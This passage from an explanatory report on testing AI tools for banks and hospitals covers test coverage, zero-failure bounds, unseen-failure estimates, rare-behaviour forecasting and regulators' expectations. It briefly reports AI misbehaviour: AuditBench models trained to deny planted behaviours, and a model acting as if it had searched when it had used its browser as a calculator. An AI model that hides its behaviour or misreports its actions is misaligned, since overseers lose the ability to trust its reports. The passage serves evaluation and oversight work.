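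The two stages gave different answers for about a third of the pairs of faults and suites. In a later retest on US insurance with a newer model, they agreed 53.6% of the time, compared with 54.9% expected by chance. Repeated runs agreed with each other 91.7% of the time, so random variation doesn't explain the mismatch. A manager at the bank who approves a test suite by reading it therefore learns little about what it will catch.

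In an audit after the main experiment, Luong and Sanyal also found serious errors in their own checklist. Of the 125 requirements, 24 misstated the rule in force, 46 had outdated or incorrect citations, and 31 rested only on sources that were non-binding or that the audit couldn't identify or verify. The remaining 24 passed, but only AI systems had checked them. The coverage figures therefore measure how well the suites match this checklist, not how well they would test compliance with the law. A bank that uses a model to draft its requirements needs a lawyer to check them before it counts how many its tests cover.

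### Does giving the model more knowledge help?

An earlier paper by the same researchers, apparently based on the same scenarios, compared the four kinds of prompt. Luong and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, published in June, tested whether a model writes better tests with an *ontology*, a structured description of an industry's concepts, rules and roles. For suites written by Claude Sonnet 4, the average coverage of the checklist was:

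| What the model received | Requirements covered | Planted faults exposed when run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Five user personas and six categories of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| Extracts of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The ontology clearly beat the personas on coverage, but its lead over the plain prompt and the text extracts could be chance. It didn't improve fault-finding. Using personas varies who asks a question, but doesn't ensure that anyone asks about a particular rule. Their poor coverage matters to banks because testing firms use personas, as Guardrails AI did at Changi Airport.

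One reason for caution is that Luong founded the company that develops the ontology platform, as the paper discloses. The researchers also meant to withhold 30% of the ontology's rules from the model to see whether it wrote tests for rules it hadn't been given. But when Luong and Sanyal checked the code for *REGATTA*, they found that it had withheld nothing in three of the five settings and only one or two rules per suite in the others.

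The June paper describes one failure that its users seem not to have anticipated. At a Vietnamese bank, a system for screening new customers handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. According to Luong and Sanyal, their "simulation gate" traced the problem to a rule that removed the accents from Vietnamese names. But the paper elsewhere describes the gate as a proposed design, so it isn't clear what software found the error or how.

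### Shared blind spots

Language models learn from much of the same text, so a model that writes tests may overlook the same things as the models that take and mark them. In *REGATTA*, the tests from all three models left out the same 22 requirements. If each of the 36 suites for an industry had independently had a 34% chance of covering a requirement, the chance of all 36 missing it would have been about one in three million. The three models also had the most trouble exposing the same two kinds of fault.

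But those gaps may come from the prompts rather than the models. Every prompt named the agent's role, and a model asked to test a compliance analyst is unlikely to write about loan disclosures. A prompt that listed the bank's products might have produced tests for some of the 22.

Defenders of automated testing can reply that scale and variety make up for much of this. No team of handlers could write 5,400 scenarios in an afternoon. The *REGATTA* suites together covered 103 of the 125 requirements (82%), while a single suite covered about a third. In AuditBench, the most successful tools generated many varied inputs.

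Generating more outputs helps find things that models produce only occasionally. If a model writes about bereavement in one letter out of 200, then 2,000 letters will include about ten. More outputs won't help with subjects that the prompt steers every model away from. Anthropic used five models both as auditors and as judges, in all 25 combinations, and found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. Averaging over the combinations reduces that bias, but doesn't help with problems that all five models miss.

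The bank can reduce shared blind spots more directly by supplying material that the models wouldn't have produced. Ombudsman decisions, notes from complaints handlers and the FCA's table of vulnerable circumstances could each be the basis for a batch of tests. The Singapore and Microsoft studies suggest that real records are hard to get, but published ombudsman decisions are readily available.

### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

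The success rates in these experiments may be too optimistic. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into a model deliberately and narrowly. Earlier research they cite found that such training changes a small, recognisable part of a model, so the behaviour may be easier to detect than one that emerges gradually from ordinary training. Their investigator also worked from the premise that each model had something to find, whereas a tester at the bank might stop after a few hours without knowing whether any failures remain.

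Researchers can also plant only the faults they have thought of. A wrong threshold or a bias towards one company is easy to describe and to recognise once found. The missing bereavement is harder to describe and to recognise, because the omission occurs in about one summary in 400 and only someone who has read the letter can see it.

Planted behaviours can be harder to find than natural failures in one respect. The AuditBench models were trained to deny what they did, while a summariser that leaves out a death does nothing to hide the omission. An investigator may also get no credit for finding a real problem that the researchers didn't plant. These effects could offset some of the others, but measuring how much would require testing the same software on natural failures.

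The bank could run such a test itself. Once a handler has reported the missing bereavement, the bank can keep the old version of the summariser and give it to a team that has search software but hasn't heard about the problem. If the team finds the problem within a week, the bank has some evidence that the software can find a failure that nobody planted. By repeating the test with ten old failures, the bank could estimate a success rate, though only for failures that somebody eventually noticed.

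## What does a clean test result say about failures not yet seen?

Suppose the bank corrects the faults its readers found in the 500 summaries, then draws a fresh random sample of 300 from the new version of the tool, and the readers find no serious failures. The new version may have none, but the sample is less than 1% of a year's output, and the rest could still contain hundreds. The clean result does limit how many there could be, if the bank drew the sample at random and the readers can recognise a failure.

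### The zero-failure bound

If a share p of all summaries has a serious failure, a random summary is free of one with probability 1 − p, and n independent summaries are all free of one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 5%, the bank would almost never see 300 clean summaries in a row. At 0.1%, it would see them 74% of the time. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample has only a 5% chance:

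(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a sample of 300 summaries comes out clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, or about 400 of the 40,000 summaries the tool writes in a year. If the true rate is above 1%, fewer than one in 20 samples of that size will come out clean.

| Clean summaries | 95% upper limit | Failures a year at that limit | Reading time at ten minutes each |
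|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,200 | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 400 | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120 | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 | 5,000 hours |

The bank has to read twice as much to halve the limit. To lower the limit to four failures a year, it would have to read three-quarters of everything the tool writes.

If the new version still omits a bereavement in one out of every 400 summaries, it affects about 100 customers a year. A sample of 300 summaries has a 47% chance of including none of these, so a clean result would be unsurprising even with readers who catch every omission.

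The upper limit is cautious, and the bank may also want a single best estimate. An estimate of zero would be too optimistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) avoids zeros by adding half a failure to the count and one to the sample size. For the bank, this gives 0.5/301, or 0.17%, which is about 66 failures a year.

The bound covers all serious failures together, including types that nobody has listed. A 1% failure rate could come from one common type or from 40 types that each affect one summary in 4,000. But the bound is much looser for small groups of customers. If 2% of complaints come from people who used an interpreter, the sample contains about six of their files, and six clean files only limit the failure rate for that group to at most 39%.

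The result also depends on what the bank counts as a serious failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. It repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure, from harmful answers only to a broad one that includes gibberish, and the comparison between models changes with the definition. The bank should therefore write down its definition before anyone reads the sample.

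The bank also has to report every failure it finds. One failure in 300 summaries raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%, or 630 summaries a year. If the bank repairs the fault, it can't drop the failed summary and claim 299 clean ones. It has to test the repaired system on a new sample that the developers haven't seen.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

The same formula shows why 10,000 prompts, the figure in Mohiuddin's guest article for AI Verify Foundation's report, are too few to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent outputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To reach a confidence C, a tester needs:

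n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C = 0.9999 and p = 0.0001, this is 9.2103 / 0.000100005, or about 92,100 prompts. Even 95% confidence takes about 30,000. Mohiuddin may have taken the reciprocal of 0.01%, which is 10,000, but while that many prompts will produce one failure on average, 37% of such samples will contain none.

Mohiuddin gives the figure "per risk category". If the bank reads random summaries, it can check each one for every category and needs only one sample. If it writes separate prompts for six categories, it needs about 550,000 prompts in total. Most testers in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred cases. Even if they had drawn those cases at random, clean results would support an upper limit of around 1% on the failure rate, which is 100 times the rate in Mohiuddin's example.

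### What the bound depends on

The formula assumes that the bank draws its test files at random from actual use, which isn't true of a scenario suite. If the tool passes all 30 cases in the pairwise suite, the formula gives a limit of about 10%, but that limit doesn't apply to a year's complaints. One suite case in five discloses a bereavement, compared with one real file in 200, and no suite case comes from a dead customer's executor. The tool might do better on real files because the suite is full of hard cases, or worse because the suite lacks some kind of letter.

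Repeating the cases doesn't solve this, and a few repeats provide little evidence even about a single case. After five clean runs of the overdraft letter, the upper limit on the tool's failure rate for that letter is still 45%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how many failures a single run can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

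A random sample from within a group can give a useful upper limit on how often a failure happens, if somebody has already thought of that failure. Suppose the bank finds the 200 or so files a year that mention a recent death, picks 50 at random, and finds that all 50 summaries mention the death. The upper limit is about 6% of 200, or 12 omissions a year. The general sample gave a limit of 400 and took six times as much reading. But the bank has to find the files first, and a keyword search will miss some of them.

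Customers also have to keep using the tool in much the same way after the test. A new type of account or a rise in mortgage rates can change what they write about. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, measured how often several of its models misbehaved in ChatGPT conversations. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. If the bank's supplier changes the model, the old sample no longer describes the tool.

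The outputs must also be independent. Suppose the 300 files come from 30 batches of ten, each scanned on one machine on one day. If a bad scan spoils a whole batch, the bank has in effect tested only 30 batches, and a clean result puts an upper limit of about 10% on the share of bad batches. Picking files from across the year avoids this problem.

Finally, the readers have to recognise failures. If they catch a share r of them, the limit becomes 3/(r × n). Readers who missed two-thirds, as the physicians did with planted errors, would raise it from 1% to 3%, or 1,200 summaries a year. If they never open the customers' letters, they can't tell that a summary has left out a bereavement, so r is zero for that failure and a clean sample of any size sets no limit on it.

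### Estimating the types that remain unseen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to *fuzzing*, which automatically tests a program with huge numbers of generated inputs. It treats each input as a captured animal and what the program does with that input as the animal's species. These methods rely most on the species seen only once or twice, because they give the best indication of how many remain unseen.

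The simplest estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the bank's original reading exercise. The readers found 60 faulty summaries among 500 and sorted the faults into 18 types, of which seven appeared once. Imagine setting aside one of the 500 summaries at random and asking whether it shows a failure type that none of the other 499 shows. Exactly seven summaries do, so the chance is 7/500, or 1.4%. The next summary the bank reads is in nearly the same position as the one set aside, so it also has about a 1.4% chance of showing a new type. In general:

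chance of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of failure types seen exactly once. If the bank had not changed the tool, about 560 summaries a year would have had a type of failure not on its list. The chance that the next faulty summary shows a new type is 7/60, or about 12%.

*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) also gives a formula for estimating the total number of types, which adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already seen, where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If four of the bank's types appeared twice, the formula adds 49/8, or about six, to the 18. The total of about 24 is best treated as a minimum, because there could be any number of types too rare to affect the counts in a sample of 500.

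Another formula uses these counts to estimate that reading 500 more summaries would reveal about four new types and reduce the chance that the next summary shows a new one from 1.4% to about 0.4%. The reading would take 83 hours, or about 20 hours for each new type. A manager can weigh those hours more easily than a reader's feeling that the list is nearly complete.

The estimates depend on how finely the team sorts failures. Suppose five of the seven types seen once are omissions of different facts, and the team merges them into "leaves out a relevant fact". That leaves only two types seen once, and the estimated chance of a new type falls to 0.4% even though the tool hasn't changed. The bank should therefore sort failures at the same level of detail throughout.

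The method can still help when a sample is clean, because the "species" it counts don't have to be failures. Böhme counts features of a program's behaviour, such as the branches of code that an input reaches. If every new error would also count as a new species, the chance of a new species is an upper limit on the chance of a new error. The bank could sort the 300 clean files by what the customer discloses. If nine kinds of circumstance appear in only one file each, about 3% of future files will involve a circumstance that the readers have never seen the tool handle. This figure shows how much of the tool's real work the test left out, but unlike Böhme's, it isn't an upper limit on the failure rate, because the tool can fail in a new way on a familiar kind of letter.

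Böhme tested some of these estimates by running a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging because the fuzzer chose new inputs partly from the results of earlier ones, as people do in an exploratory session, so the inputs weren't independent random draws. But the result may not carry over from billions of generated inputs to 40 handwritten letters.

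### What two reviewers' overlap shows

*Capture-recapture* estimates how many types of failure remain unseen from the overlap between what two reviewers find. Biologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose two reviewers work separately through the same summaries. The first finds 12 failure types and the second finds 10, with six in common. The first reviewer found six of the second's ten, which suggests that she finds 60% of whatever is there. If her 12 types are 60% of the total, the total is 20:

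12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 types, so about four remain unseen. This estimate is rough, because a small change in the overlap changes it a lot. The estimated total would be 15 with eight types in common, leaving one unseen, and 30 with four in common, leaving 12 unseen.

It also assumes that the first reviewer is no more likely to find a type the second found than one the second missed. Reviewers with the same habits break this assumption. Suppose the tool has 30 failure types, 20 visible in the summary and 10 visible only to someone who opens the original letter. Neither reviewer opens the letters. Working independently, one could easily find 12 of the 20 visible types and the other could find 10, with six in common. The formula again gives 20, but 14 types remain unseen instead of four, including the missing bereavement.

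If the reviewers have different specialities, the estimate is too high instead. A reviewer who checks only figures and one who checks only tone may have almost no findings in common, even if together they have found nearly everything. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous for the bank, and more likely when both reviewers have had the same training and use the same screen. The bank should treat the estimate of four as a minimum and have at least one reviewer read each letter before opening the summary.

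### Limits on proving very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced the limits of the zero-failure bound decades ago. A common target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical amount of testing could confirm such a rate. By the 3/n rule, confirming it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take about 34 years.

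Engineers can install several independently written versions of a program and let them vote. The calculated chance of a joint failure is then very low, but Butler and Finelli argued that the calculation assumes the versions fail independently, and that confirming this at such low rates would again take an impractical amount of testing. The bank has the same problem if it relies on agreement between two language models, since both might omit a death.

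Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They found that if a system has run for some time without failing, somebody with almost no prior knowledge of it should give roughly even odds that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. Claiming much better odds requires other evidence, such as experience with similar systems, and they argued that no such evidence was strong enough to support the aviation target.

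Suppose that, before the test, every failure rate for the summariser is equally likely. After n clean summaries, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The bank produces about 160 summaries per working day, so after 300 clean ones, the chance of getting through the next two working days without a serious failure is about even. The chance of a whole year without one is 301/40,301, or less than 1%. A bank with good reason to expect a low failure rate could start from a more optimistic assumption, but the extra confidence would come from that reason, not from the test.

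A bank doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion for summaries, and 3,000 clean summaries would support an upper limit of one in 1,000. But no sample can support a claim that there are no failures. Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that a tester can't report with any confidence that no vulnerability exists, however long a fuzzer runs without finding one.

He also discusses an objection Rushby made in 1992. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because a bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 12 tonnes will also hold 11. Software can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs, so there is "little justification for extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones". There is some evidence of this in language models. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the worst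 rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in seven million to about one in 700.

Rushby's objection is serious for scenario tests, because a tool's success on the overdraft letter is little evidence that it would succeed on the same letter with one phrase changed. The objection matters less for the zero-failure bound, which requires only a random sample of the letters the tool will receive and doesn't assume that similar letters get similar results.

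### Forecasting rare behaviour

The zero-failure bound uses only whether each output failed. Recent forecasting methods also use how close each input came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test input will produce a specified behaviour, measures how this probability rises among the riskiest inputs, and extends the trend to a larger number of inputs.

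Suppose the bank estimates, for each of 1,000 letters, the chance that the tool will omit a disclosed vulnerability. The riskiest letter in 100 has a 0.1% chance and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), because the highest scores tend to rise in a straight line as the number of inputs grows tenfold. Here, the scores are −1.93 and −1.53, so each tenfold increase adds about 0.41:

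| Riskiest letter in | Score | Chance of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 5% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% (forecast) |

The actual method fits the line to the ten highest scores instead of two points. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested it on questions designed to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

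These tests drew the small and large sets from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The paper explains that forecasts come out too low when real use includes a rare, risky kind of input that the test set lacks. If executors write one in every 2,000 complaint letters, a sample of 500 letters has a 78% chance of containing none of theirs, and a trend fitted to other customers' letters may not apply to letters from executors.

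Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that its worst failures follow the forecast more closely. In their two main experiments, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. They tried it on models with up to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A bank that buys access to a model usually can't retrain it this way.

Measuring small probabilities may also take thousands of outputs for each input. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with *importance sampling*. They alter the model so that it fails more often, then give each failure less weight to correct for the change. Suppose the altered model fails in 50 of 500 outputs, and each of those 50 is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original model. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated rate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. In their tests, this took 10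 to 20 times fewer outputs than ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's internal workings and a judge that recognises the failure, so the bank would probably have to rely on ordinary repeated runs.

All these forecasts start from a named behaviour. Williams and colleagues combined forecasting with a search for new types of misbehaviour. They took ChatGPT conversations from before a new model's release, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They did this in retrospect for three of the four releases. They then compared the results with the new model's behaviour in real use. Across several releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time.

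Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at how it had behaved in use. For 11 of the 20 kinds, the forecasts were closer than the previous model's rates, but on average they were no better. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live system. OpenAI's own models counted the cases, so the study measures agreement between two sets of automatic verdicts.

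The bank could do much the same by running last year's complaint files through a new version of the summariser. Summarising a file is simpler than chatting in one respect, because the file is complete before the summariser starts. But Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attached files, and complaint files contain many attachments. The bank would need to use the same scanner, document search and prompt as the live system.

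Williams and colleagues also calculated how common a new type of failure would have to be for their search of real conversations to find it. They assumed that there were at most ten new types, and that an automatic audit would detect any that appeared at least ten times. Among about 700,000 replies, a type that affects one in 35,000 should appear about 20 times, and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten types this common, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's replies, so under these assumptions any that exist affect less than about 0.003% of replies.

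The 3/n rule would give a limit nearly seven times lower for 700,000 clean replies, but only if a single appearance were enough to identify a new failure. Requiring ten appearances is more realistic but makes small samples much less informative. With 500 summaries, the bank could rule out only new types of failure that affect at least about 4% of summaries, or 1,600 a year. To rule out one as rare as the missing bereavement, it would have to check about 8,000 summaries.

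Even a failure that appears ten times in an audit may go undetected. The main evidence that the audit works is that it would have found calculator hacking in an earlier model before release, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. An audit of summaries without the original letters could include 100 summaries that omit a bereavement and detect none of the omissions.

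## What do regulators ask of firms?

Regulators mostly hold a firm responsible for how it treats its customers or patients, and let the firm decide how to test its AI tools. Banks have long had more detailed guidance on testing, but regulators wrote it for models that predict numbers, and much of it doesn't work for models that produce text.

### Why a bank can't back-test a summary

In banking, *validation* is a critical review of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. One of its main tools is *back-testing*, which compares a model's past predictions with what happened later. If a model predicts that 3% of 10,000 new loans, or about 300, will default within a year, and 420 do, the bank knows that the prediction was too low. Nobody has to label the loans, because the bank can use its record of which borrowers defaulted as the reference answers.

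A summary makes no prediction, so no later event shows what it should have contained. The bank could try checking summaries against ombudsman decisions. Suppose 1,000 customers a year take their complaints to the ombudsman and 300 of them win. Some win because a summary misled the handler, but others win because the handler misread the bank's policy or because new evidence came to light. The 1,000 also leave out customers who gave up after the standard reply, as the widow did.

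Back-testing can still work for a narrower output, such as a flag for the fact most likely to decide a complaint, at least for cases that reach the ombudsman.

The other parts of validation carry over better. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, divides validation into three parts, and outcomes analysis is the one that includes back-testing:

| Part of validation | For a loan-default model | For the complaints summariser |
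|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Ask why income and past arrears should predict default | Ask what the prompt tells the model to include, and whether the whole file reaches it |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare predicted defaults with actual ones | Have people compare summaries with the original letters, since no outcome is available |
| Ongoing monitoring | Watch for changes in borrowers or the economy | Watch for new kinds of complaint and changes to the supplier's model |

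### US banks

The Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) on 17 April 2026. This bank guidance wouldn't cover the complaints summariser, because it defines a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates" and a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". For tools outside its scope, a bank is supposed to choose controls using its existing risk-management practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the agency's 2011 guidance at the same time, so a bank can't rely on that.

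SR 26-2 isn't binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The guidance's most useful idea for a summariser is "effective challenge", in which independent experts criticise a model and have enough influence to get it changed. These experts could look for failures that nobody had listed, but the guidance doesn't call for this or explain how to do it.

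The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for bank examiners. The bulletin announcing it, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), uses the US government's new name for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners that controls could be stricter where a failure would do more harm, however sophisticated the technology is. A basic program that can move money may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

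The framework is guidance too. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), an examiner can't issue a formal finding against a bank merely for departing from it. The law firm adds that consumer protection and money laundering laws still apply when a bank uses AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework for "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

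Examiners can sort uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors, including how reversible a decision is, how independently the system acts and how sensitive its data is. The complaints summariser would probably fall into one of the middle tiers. A handler makes each decision, which points to a low tier. But Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the lowest tier as tools that aren't exposed to sensitive data, and complaint letters mention deaths, debts and illnesses.

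The handler's involvement should count for less if she can't see what the tool left out. Greenberg Traurig reports that, under the framework, a human reviewer may need expertise, authority, and enough information and time, and that approving outputs in high volume can undermine oversight. A handler who has three minutes and sees only the summary doesn't have enough time or information.

According to Greenberg Traurig, the framework refers to adversarial, subjective and red-team tests and to LLM judges. Steptoe adds that a single validation before release may not be enough when outputs vary or the supplier changes the model. Red-teaming can find unexpected failures, but it usually looks for misuse, not for omissions from honest letters. Among the errors in the framework, Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) picks out false statements about fees, rates, account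 status or policies. A test for such statements would pass a truthful summary that omitted a death.

The framework may still lead a bank to investigate an unlisted failure after somebody finds it. Legal 500 reports that a bank may need to identify everyone affected by an error, assess the harm to each person and have someone independently check the remedy. Once a handler reports that the summary left out the bereavement, the bank would have to search a year's letters for other mentions of a death. It can do this only if it has kept the letters as well as the summaries.

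Examiners have asked more about control of AI systems than about the quality of their outputs. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 report based on unnamed sources, describes questions about human oversight, suppliers, customer data and "kill switches" that shut a system down. By October, examiners were also asking how banks limit AI agents and track their decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank could answer all of these questions well without anyone having checked an AI system's output, such as a summary of a letter, against its source.

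### UK banks

The nearest British equivalent to SR 26-2 is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees the financial soundness of banks. It took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The PRA's definition of a model allows for qualitative outputs, so it can cover a tool that writes text. The PRA expects banks within the statement's scope to record such a model in an inventory, rate its risk, have independent people validate it and restrict its use where validation has found weaknesses. These expectations, which are not rules, should lead validators to look for a model's limitations, but they don't prescribe a search for failures that nobody has listed.

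The binding rules that matter most to the complaints summariser cover complaint handling and apply whether or not a bank uses AI. The FCA requires a bank to investigate each complaint "competently, diligently and impartially". If the summary leaves out the husband's death and the handler never learns of it, she may not have met that standard, and the bank can't use the summary's test results as an excuse.

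Another FCA complaints rule comes close to requiring a search for unlisted failures. A bank must take reasonable steps to identify and remedy recurring or systemic problems that its complaints reveal, which may include problems that were never on a test plan. The Consumer Duty also requires firms to monitor customer outcomes, including whether some groups do worse than others. Reviewers who read files one at a time may miss such differences. But none of these rules specifies a sample size, a method of reading or an acceptable error rate.

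The FCA also runs AI Live Testing, a voluntary scheme in which firms try out AI systems in real use with the regulator's support. The first group of firms, which included NatWest, started in late 2025. Real use exposes a system to letters that no scenario writer would have invented, but someone still has to check the summaries against them.

### Medical devices

Health regulators have more power than bank regulators to demand evidence before release, but only over software that counts as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before they go on sale. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions likely to cause such harm if they happened again.

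This reporting duty covers failures that nobody had listed, but only if someone connects the harm to the device. If an AI summary leaves out a patient's allergy and the patient reacts badly to a drug, the hospital may record a prescribing error without checking the summary, and the manufacturer then has nothing to report.

The FDA's recent statements on testing AI are mostly not binding. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends what manufacturers should tell the agency about performance tests and plans for monitoring devices after release. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect changes in it, which suggests the agency had not yet settled on a method.

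In Great Britain, regulations that took effect in June 2025 require medical device manufacturers to collect and assess information about their devices for as long as they are in use. This comes closer to searching for failures than waiting for incident reports does, though it starts after release. NHS England warns in its 2025 guidance on AI note-taking tools that software that summarises with generative AI is likely to count as a medical device, so binding duties may apply to a hospital's summariser that don't apply to a bank's.

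The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK device regulator, is also using a voluntary programme called AI Airlock to work out how to assess such products. Its pilot included a Philips tool that drafts the concluding section of radiology reports, where several wordings can be equally good.

### The EU, Singapore and NIST

The EU AI Act has more specific binding duties on testing, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Their providers must:

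- identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance;
- collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release, and evaluate any further risks that the data reveals.

Before release, the duty covers risks that a provider could reasonably have foreseen, including those it did not list. A provider of a high-risk system for British banks could hardly call bereavement unforeseeable, because the FCA's guidance names it. The duty also covers unforeseeable failures once monitoring reveals them.

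The Act doesn't set the thresholds. A provider might decide that its tool's summaries may omit a disclosed vulnerability for at most 1% of the files that contain one. To support that limit with 95% confidence, it would need about 300 summaries of such files with no such omission. But a provider can set a threshold only for a failure it has already described, so it would do well to read one set of outputs without a set list of failures to look for, choose its metrics, and then test the system on a fresh sample.

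These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as assessing creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Summarising complaints for a bank isn't a listed use, so the high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to the complaints summariser even in the EU.

Singapore's Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models is voluntary. A version that IMDA published for consultation in 2025 recommends tests for four common risks: hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. These tests could help a firm that has no testing plan. But a bank could test for all four risks and still miss a summary that leaves out a death, because the summary could be true and polite, disclose nothing confidential and involve no attack.

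The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks firms more directly to search for unanticipated failures, though it cannot require them to. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) calls for regular work to identify "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks". It also calls for ways to track risks that nobody yet has a metric for, which is roughly the bank's situation. In 2026 NIST also drafted a document on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and comments closed in October. Even a final version would bind a firm only if a regulator or a contract adopted it.

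### Flexible principles or fixed tests

The usual case for flexibility is that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, gives this as the likely reason SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC has asked how examiners can tell careless adoption from controlled experiments, because banks may need room to try new tools before relying on them.

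Flexible rules also suit the range of tasks firms use AI for. A test designed for a chatbot that quotes interest rates would be little use for checking a bank's complaint summaries. And if a regulator published a fixed list of failures, many firms would test only for those.

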